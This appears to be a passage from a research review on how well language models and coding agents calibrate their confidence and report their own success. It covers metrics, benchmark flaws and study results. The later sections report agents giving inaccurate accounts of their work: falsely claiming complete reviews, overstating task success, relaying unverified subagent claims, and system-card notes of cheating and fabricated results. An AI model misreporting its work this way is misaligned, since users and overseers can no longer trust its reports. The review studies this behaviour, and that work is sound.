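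In guidance on verifying forecasts, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration, but not resolution. A developer with enough past outcomes can remove a stable bias by fitting a simple rule, without prompting the model again. A second prompt or a long review is worthwhile only if it does something the rule can't.

### Small samples and the choice of bins

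A hundred tasks are enough to detect a large bias but too few to measure discrimination well. With a success rate of 30%, the observed rate has a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, so a bias of 40 points is well beyond what chance would produce. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings before starting work, Kaddour and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62 from 100 tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the true figure could be anywhere from no discrimination to a useful amount.

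The problem is worse when one outcome is rare. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). One model made nine errors and the other eight, so every figure for discrimination depends on how the models happened to rate those few wrong answers.

Random variation within bins also inflates ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ratings that are all close to 70%. With one task in each bin, every gap is about 0.3 or 0.7, and the expected ECE is 0.42. With ten tasks in each bin, it is still about 0.11. An ECE of that size from 100 tasks may therefore reflect only random variation.

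Using fewer bins reduces this noise, but overrated and underrated tasks can again end up in the same bin and cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared several ways of calculating ECE, found large errors in all of them on small samples, and advises against measuring calibration on so little data. Above 300 samples, many of the methods performed about equally well. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a general classification algorithm instead of bins to learn how outcomes depend on ratings.

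The choice of bins can change a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues also estimated confidence with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With ten bins, the probe and the models' stated confidence had almost the same ECE, 0.034 and 0.033. With 15 bins, the probe looked clearly worse on the same ratings and outcomes, at 0.050 against 0.037.

*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, on small samples, Murphy's decomposition also overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score. Each bin's success rate partly reflects luck, which won't carry over to new tasks. Measuring a correction's benefit therefore requires tasks that weren't used to choose it.

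### Ratings piled on a few values

The six models that Dai and Wang studied used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Most bins are then nearly or completely empty, and ECE depends on the gaps in two or three bins. Michael and colleagues put ratings of exactly 100% in a separate bin, which keeps claims of certainty apart from ratings such as 92%. When ratings take so few values, plotting them separately for successes and failures is often more informative than any summary number.

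The many ties also complicate the scoring because some measures, unlike AUROC, depend on how the software sorts tied tasks. For one such measure, Meyer and colleagues averaged over all possible orders.

A model that gives mostly high ratings may still have better information about which of its answers are right. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or above. The researchers also let the models pass on each question, with one point for a right answer, two points off for a wrong one and nothing for passing, so passing was the better choice only if the chance of being right was below two thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions they had rated at 90 or above. At least one of the two responses must have been a poor guide to the chance of being right, and the researchers could not have found the conflict from the ratings alone.

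### Flawed answer keys

All these measures assume that the recorded outcome is correct. If the answer key is wrong and the model is right, a confident correct answer counts as a confident error, and the model appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues found such cases when they checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had rejected. In one, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. After these corrections and the removal of one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude. However, checking only rejected answers can only make a model look better, because it misses wrong answers that were marked correct.

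The effect is much larger on difficult benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models have looked extremely overconfident. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the set and corrected 1,143 items. On items where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error, a squared variant of ECE on a 0–100 scale, fell from 63 to 28. Over the full set, the calibration error fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the measured miscalibration remained. The reviewers also used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign that an item needed attention, which made errors that had lowered the models' scores easier to find than errors that had raised them.

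A set of tests determines whether a coding agent's work counts as correct. Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 real software changes. Dan, Da and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of them in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). By their categories, about 400 had the kind of defect that can make correct work fail, such as tests for behaviour missing from the instructions. One test expected the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". Another 56 gave away part of the solution or had tests too weak to catch a wrong one. Many of the repairs only tidied the grading files, so fewer than 480 tasks can have given wrong results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

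Weak tests, by contrast, make overconfidence look smaller than it is. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and found that one in five of the leading agents' repairs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

The agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied had success rates of 22% to 35%. By a rough calculation, the true rates would be 52% to 65% if 30% of the tasks were defective and a correct solution to each of those was marked as a failure. Each model's average self-rating after the work would still be too high, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the excess would shrink from 34 points to about 4.

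## Confidence in single answers

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models could often judge whether their own answers were true and whether they knew the answer to a question. But later, broader tests, which Meyer and colleagues review, found systematic overconfidence and large differences between prompts.

### Eleven models on six question sets

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Across all the questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

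The six question sets gave very different results. The table shows averages over the 11 models, with the bias calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Correct | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
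| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating ready-made answers | 69% | 52% | +17 |

The overall figure of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. With only the first two sets, the models would have looked underconfident, because every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rated itself too low on both.

Part of this underconfidence may come from the format. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models had to divide 100% among all the options, which may encourage them to leave a few percent on each wrong one. A model that is right 96% of the time can also underestimate its accuracy by far more than it can overestimate it. But the models were overconfident by 25 points on the logic puzzles, which used the same format.

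The puzzles' difficulty also depended on the model. Four models solved about 96% of them and stated an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% of the same puzzles but stated an average confidence of 78%, so only the models that found the puzzles hard were heavily overconfident.

For HaluEval, Michael and colleagues gave each model a short passage, a question and a ready-made answer, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half the answers were deliberately false. OpenAI's o3 gave an average estimate of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4's average was 96%.

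### Guessing when someone will die

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval. Each question describes a person by sex and an age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is correct within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

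The true chance comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For each age i, these give qᵢ, the probability that a person who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. The probability that someone alive at age a survives to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, the chance of being close enough is then

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, added up over the ages i from k − r to k + r

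Suppose 300 of every 1,000 men alive at 25 die at ages 73 to 83. A guess of 78 then has a 30% chance of being within five years, and a well-calibrated model's confidence in it will be 30%. The score is calculated from death rates rather than individual deaths, so luck doesn't affect it. The mortality tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and that guess's chance of success measures how hard the question is before any model has answered it.

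The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, so they were almost equally good at guessing and differed mainly in their confidence.

With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest margins, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

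Reasoning models estimated their chances much more accurately than chat models. Their stated chances averaged 53.5%, compared with an actual 54.2%, while those of chat models averaged 66.5%, compared with an actual 52.8%. The average correlation between stated and actual chances was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of about 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The table gives the slopes for six of the models. The last column gives the share of answers in which an automated judge found strong evidence that the model had used specific values from the life tables, which are public and probably in the training text.

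| Model | Type | Stated | Actual | Slope | Used table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 | 0% |

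The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are weak evidence about self-rating, because a model that has memorized the tables can calculate the chance without judging its own uncertainty. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 are better evidence. In the 692 answers where the judge found no sign of the tables, its stated chance was 52.7% and its actual chance was 54.3%.

The advantage of reasoning models was also much smaller on trivia, where models can't work out the answer. On BoolQ, reasoning models were overconfident by 8 points and chat models by 12. Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly perfect on LifeEval, stated 99% confidence on BoolQ but was right 85% of the time.

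### Two readings of the hard-easy effect

The models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s. They call it the hard-easy effect and disagree about its cause.

On one reading, a model's confidence is a noisy signal that responds too little to difficulty. For example, a model that always states a number halfway between 60% and its true chance of being right will state 40% when its chance is 20%, and 75% when its chance is 90%. It is overconfident on the hard question and underconfident on the easy one. If its true chances average 60% over a whole set of questions, these errors cancel and it has no overall bias in its own favour.

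The other explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. That motive should raise ratings on easy questions too, or at least not lower them. The underconfidence on SciQ, SAT-EN and LifeEval's widest margin therefore supports the first explanation, which Michael and colleagues also prefer.

It doesn't rule out a smaller tendency to overstate confidence, in addition to the noise. On LifeEval, chat models' stated confidence exceeded their actual chances of being right by 14 points on average, and a weak response to difficulty doesn't by itself produce an excess over the whole set. But this excess could arise without any motive to overstate. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on almost every question, and would have had no overall bias on a set where 80% of its answers were right. If most training questions are fairly easy, a model may state 80% by default. Michael and colleagues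 add that people and machines all lack some relevant knowledge without being aware of it, which can also make their confidence too high.

Separating these explanations requires the model's ratings of the same answers when someone else has given them.

### Newer models

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models, some from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

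Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so not all models are overconfident. In one category, nobody could answer the questions without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models were underconfident even on these, which complicates the hard-easy effect. They stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. The prompt may have helped by telling them that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Models may be able to avoid overconfidence on hard questions when the difficulty is obvious and they have a suitable confidence figure to use.

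*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested even newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models read values from charts and answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. They received only the relevant documents in one condition and had to search a whole folder in the other.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, stated | GPT-5.6 Sol, correct | Fable 5, stated | Fable 5, correct |
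|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Whole folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but only because they were easy. Its average confidence stayed at about 98% when its accuracy fell by 18 points. Fable 5's average confidence also changed little, so it was 8 points below its accuracy on the charts and 8 points above it on the whole folder. Its individual ratings were still somewhat informative. On the whole folder, it was right in 89% of the cases it rated at 90 or above and in only one of the six it rated below 60.

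The models' overconfidence on documents is probably somewhat smaller than these figures indicate, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". The six tested models had given ratings of 80 or above to 72% of the answers marked wrong. In a provisional regrading, that share fell to about 50%.

The largest errors appear on the hardest questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* lists accuracy and calibration error for more than 50 models. All 22 models with less than 10% accuracy had calibration errors between 69 and 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. The most accurate model, at 55%, had an error of 39. Other factors also matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model both had 46% accuracy, but Gemini's error was 51 and the other model's was 20.

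The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates the overconfidence of older models. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance on it if it was multiple choice. This selects for questions those models got wrong, including ones where a plausible wrong answer had misled them. The faulty answer keys that Zhai and colleagues corrected also add to the measured error.

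On some tasks, the ratings don't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so a rating of 90% mainly indicated which model had produced it. However, this is only one narrow task.

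A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but models that know more don't always do so more readily. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, but came only 15th on a measure of how often models decline or admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

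### Confident wording and the people who read it

Most users decide whether to check an answer from wording such as "It's definitely Tarawa" or "I think it's Tarawa", because they never see the model's confidence as a percentage. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines such wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, with examples that showed how to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Native or advanced speakers classified GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their judgments labelled the Llama models' expressions.

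Answers with strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure", should almost never be wrong, but 15% of GPT-4o's were, as were 39% of Llama 70B's and 49% of Llama 8B's. GPT-4o's wording was slightly informative about whether an answer was right. In English, 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with about 19% of all its answers. Llama's wording was uninformative. In German, the 8B model got about 77% of all questions wrong, and the error rate for its strongly worded answers was also 77%.

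GPT-4o's wording also followed the conventions of each language. It used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers. Its accuracy in the two languages was nearly the same, so much of the difference in apparent confidence was stylistic.

Rathi and colleagues tested how readers respond by recruiting 45 bilingual participants for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, which offset the benefit of the model's more frequent hedging in Japanese.

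Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate of reliance by the rate of error to estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer when the wording is strong. The estimate was 7% for GPT-4o in English, 12% for GPT-4o in Japanese, and 55% for Llama 8B in Japanese. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different questions and the participants never saw the answers. A reader who sees an implausible answer may check it even if it is worded confidently. Leaving out expressions of certainty would not solve the problem, since people in earlier experiments relied even more on plain statements such as "The answer is…" than on strongly worded ones.

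## Agents' estimates and reports of their own success

So far, agents seem to overestimate their success more than models that answer single questions do. This is despite having far more evidence about their chances, since they read files, run commands and see error messages as they work. The 11 models that answered single questions overestimated their accuracy by 9 points on average. In two studies from 2026, agents that rated their success on coding and terminal tasks, before or after the work, overestimated it by 13 to 77 points. The agents' tasks were harder, which probably explains part of the difference.

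### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

The estimates came from a second agent that ran the same model as the agent doing the work. Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it read the record of the first agent's steps at three points. Afterwards, it inspected the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimated the chance that the patch solved the task.

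| Moment of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Before the work, Gemini's estimates were so close to 100% that they hardly distinguished one task from another. Comparing the three models' forecasts from that stage would not have helped either, because all three gave the same forecast, pass or fail, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

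The agents' estimates fell during the work, which brought the averages closer to the actual success rates. Halfway through, Claude's average was only 10 points too high. But the estimates did not fall mainly on the tasks that later failed, as they should have if the agents were noticing real problems. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A developer who stopped every run once the estimate fell below some level would have stopped successful runs about as often as failing ones.

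By the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate was 17%, 10 points below its 27% success rate, so the method can detect underestimates. Faulty tests may account for most of Claude's apparent overestimate after the work, but they cannot explain this result. If the tests rejected some correct patches, Claude's true success rate was above 27% and it underestimated itself by more than 10 points.

The agents were more confident once the work was finished. Claude's average estimate of success rose from 17% during the work to 61% afterwards, although the share of tasks it solved was the same. The agents saw different material at the two points and answered different questions. During the work, they read a record of unfinished steps, with a prompt that told them to look for signs of confusion. Afterwards, they saw a complete patch. The rise may therefore reflect the material and the prompt more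 than any new evidence about success.

One task shows how a patch can falsely reassure a reviewer. The agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work began, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath, without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% and wrote that the logic seemed sound. The patch failed, so the earlier estimate was more accurate. Code can look coherent even when it uses the wrong option name.

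Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better in estimates made before the work than in those made afterwards (AUROC was 0.02 to 0.09 higher), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Seeing the patch raised GPT's average estimate by only 3 points and lowered those of the other two models, which gives the idea little support. The data don't establish that the qutebrowser case is typical.

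Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. This comparison covers errors in both directions, but successes and failures received such similar estimates that it mainly shows again that the estimates were high. The overestimation shrank when reviewers were prompted to search for bugs, and it remained when GPT and Gemini judged each other's patches.

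### When the working agent gives the estimate

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. After each call, the model estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed.

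All ten models were overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning training were no better than the others at estimating their own success, and were sometimes worse.

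The Sonnet models picked up some useful evidence. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so discrimination improved in the early steps. On tasks they went on to fail, confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, and late in the work it had risen enough to make discrimination worse than at the start. Discrimination recovered for several of the Sonnet models when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on their submitted answers. But of all ten models, only four, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after the work than after the first step.

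Confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. An agent whose earlier reasoning is still in the conversation may be less likely to doubt that reasoning than a second agent that reads it for signs of confusion. But the studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the opposite trends. In both studies, seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the estimate.

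Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their success on 1,140 short Python exercises before starting work. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve an exercise before rating it. Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted more successes than it achieved, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the exercises they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability increased among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

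A further experiment tested whether experience of failure makes models less overconfident. A model received nine offers of programming work in a row, and the earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation. If it accepted an offer, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose exercises that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect judgement would average 50 cents per offer.

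After eight offers, every model still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only moderately, but by the fifth offer it accepted only about half the work, and its profits rose. Sonnet had not become better at telling easy exercises from hard ones. It earned more because it began using that ability to choose its work, which a model that accepts everything does not do.

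The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from estimates that were too high. Greater caution helped here without any new information about which tasks would fail.

### Small models and large ones

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two models small enough to run on an ordinary personal device with the much larger GLM-5.2. In each task, the agent typed commands in a terminal to configure systems, repair code or process data. The tasks came from two sets, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

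Each model read only the instructions for a task and estimated the probability that it would succeed. The researchers averaged five of these estimates. The same model then attempted the task up to 32 times. This is a stronger test than a single attempt because it gives a success rate for every task, instead of one pass or fail that could depend heavily on luck.

| Model | TBLite, predicted | TBLite, solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, solved |
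|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The three models' success rates on TBLite differed by 31 points, but their predictions differed by only 9, so the weakest model was the most overconfident. All three lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by slightly less than their success rates fell. The hard-easy effect thus appears again, both between models and between sets of tasks. The measure could have shown underconfidence, but no model's average prediction was too low.

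GLM-5.2 and Qwen both predicted 88% success on a task that involved a login for a web service. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. The estimate would make sense for a typical competent agent, but it was right only for GLM-5.2. Qwen's estimate was closer on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

On that second task, however, Qwen did not recognise its failure afterwards. When it reviewed the records of its 32 attempts, it scored 31 as successes. Suvarna and colleagues repeated this kind of review for every task, with each model picking the most promising of Qwen's 32 attempts. On TBLite, a random pick would have passed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen's own picks passed 54% of the time, somewhat better than chance, while those of GLM-5.2, a stronger model, passed 65% of the time.

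### What agents write when they finish

Most users never ask an agent for the probability that it succeeded. They read its final report, such as "All tests pass and the login page now works." An agent can write such a report without estimating its chance of success, so the report can be false even if the model would give a low estimate when asked. Several studies have checked these reports against records of what the agents did, but they did not also collect probability estimates from the same agents, so they can't show how often the reports and estimates disagree.

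Agents' reports can also make their work sound better or worse than it was. Researchers who look only for exaggeration will miss understatement, even if it is just as common. To show that reports favour the agent, they must look equally hard for both.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five long review jobs. One job was to audit the security of a billing service with 100 files, and another was to condense a software team's 519 planning documents into a short brief. The prompts asked the agents to state how they had scoped their review. Each of the eight commercial models can process enough text at once to read all the material.

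A program then compared the files with the record of the agent's tool calls. It counted a file as touched if a tool's output had included even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from those runs with the list of untouched files. It found that 409 reports falsely claimed a complete review, 213 did not mention the gap and 152 admitted it. Smyth and colleagues describe the first two groups, or 80% of the 774 reports, as misleading.

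The table shows how this came out for five of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Failing to disclose a gap in a review is less serious than making a false claim. A good reviewer may reasonably search for the important files and skip the rest, and Grok does differ from the other models in how rarely it made false claims. But the agents had been asked to state the scope of their review, so those that didn't mention the gap left part of the request unanswered. If only false claims are counted, the figure for incomplete reviews is 53%.

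Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim was little guide to how much an agent had read. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

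Smyth and colleagues then tested whether dividing the work would help. In 600 further runs, six Claude and GPT models had to use subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the job. In another 600, the models had to work alone. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Users would still see fewer misleading reports in total, 183 instead of 276, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

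The study did not look for understatement. A run that touched every file was counted in the table's first column without the judging model reading its report, so an agent that had read everything but described its review as a quick sample would not have appeared as an error. The results show that false claims of completeness are common on such jobs, but not that agents overstate their work more often than they understate it. They also don't give a typical rate for everyday work, because the researchers made the jobs long and complicated after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

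Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes, both in post-training. If graders see only the final report, they may give a lower score to one that admits a gap than to one that claims to have covered everything. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished the work when it claimed to, and so never had to learn the difference. The study tested neither explanation. OpenAI has offered an explanation like the first for false claims by its model o3, and rewarded admissions of failure on impossible tasks to reduce such claims. Even so, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Under either explanation, a model could learn what a successful report looks like and claim success without overrating its own work.

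Developers track the problem in their system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding. Research & Development World, a trade magazine, quotes a passage from the same card about "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". All these categories cover only errors that make the model look better, so the counts also can't show whether models overstate their success more often than they understate it.

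### False reports in real projects

Real software projects contain the same kinds of claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and coding agents. They started with cases in which a developer challenged something in a report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some of them in more than one way:

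| Problem | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The overstatements usually had some basis in fact. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unfulfilled. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. In both cases, the agent had good evidence for a narrower claim than the one it made.

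After such an error was challenged, developers wrote an average of 4.3 messages before the matter was settled, and the agents spent an average of 13 minutes on it. Half of the cases took the agent less than 6 minutes, so a few long ones raise the average.

The 69.3% figure is the share of overstatements among errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so it is weak evidence of whether agents overstate their success more often than they understate it. Developers object when a promised feature doesn't work, but they have little reason to complain when an agent has done more than it reported. Yang and colleagues' classification also has no category for understated success.

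To estimate how common false reports are, the researchers also drew reports at random rather than relying on complaints. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37% covers every kind of false claim, including wrong counts and mistaken explanations that may not make the work look better, so it is not a rate of overclaiming.

The agents' own records contained enough information to catch many of the false claims in their reports. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the preceding steps, and told it to check for the types of error they had found. It flagged 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When given only a general request to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of those the annotators had marked.

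### An audit that checked admissions too

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, come closest to testing whether agents' reports tend to overstate or understate their success. They had five models build new agents from written requirements, add features to existing agents or improve an agent's score on a benchmark. For the building and improvement tasks, they compared each final report with the record of the work, the delivered files and the feedback the model had received along the way. They checked both reports that claimed completion and those that admitted partial completion or failure.

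| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In one of the contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output for both test cases, but it had never run that version. In another, both test cases scored 5 out of 100, and one round later Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and validated. A failure on hidden tests did not count against a report, because the model could not have known about it.

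If contradictions were equally likely in both kinds of report, the chance that all nine would fall among the 40 claims of completion would be about 1.6%. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although this calculation treats the reports as independent and they come from only five models.

The audit could also detect errors that made the work look worse, and one of the nine reports contained one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but one of them had scored 36 and later 22. The same report left out four tasks whose scores had fallen in the version the model delivered.

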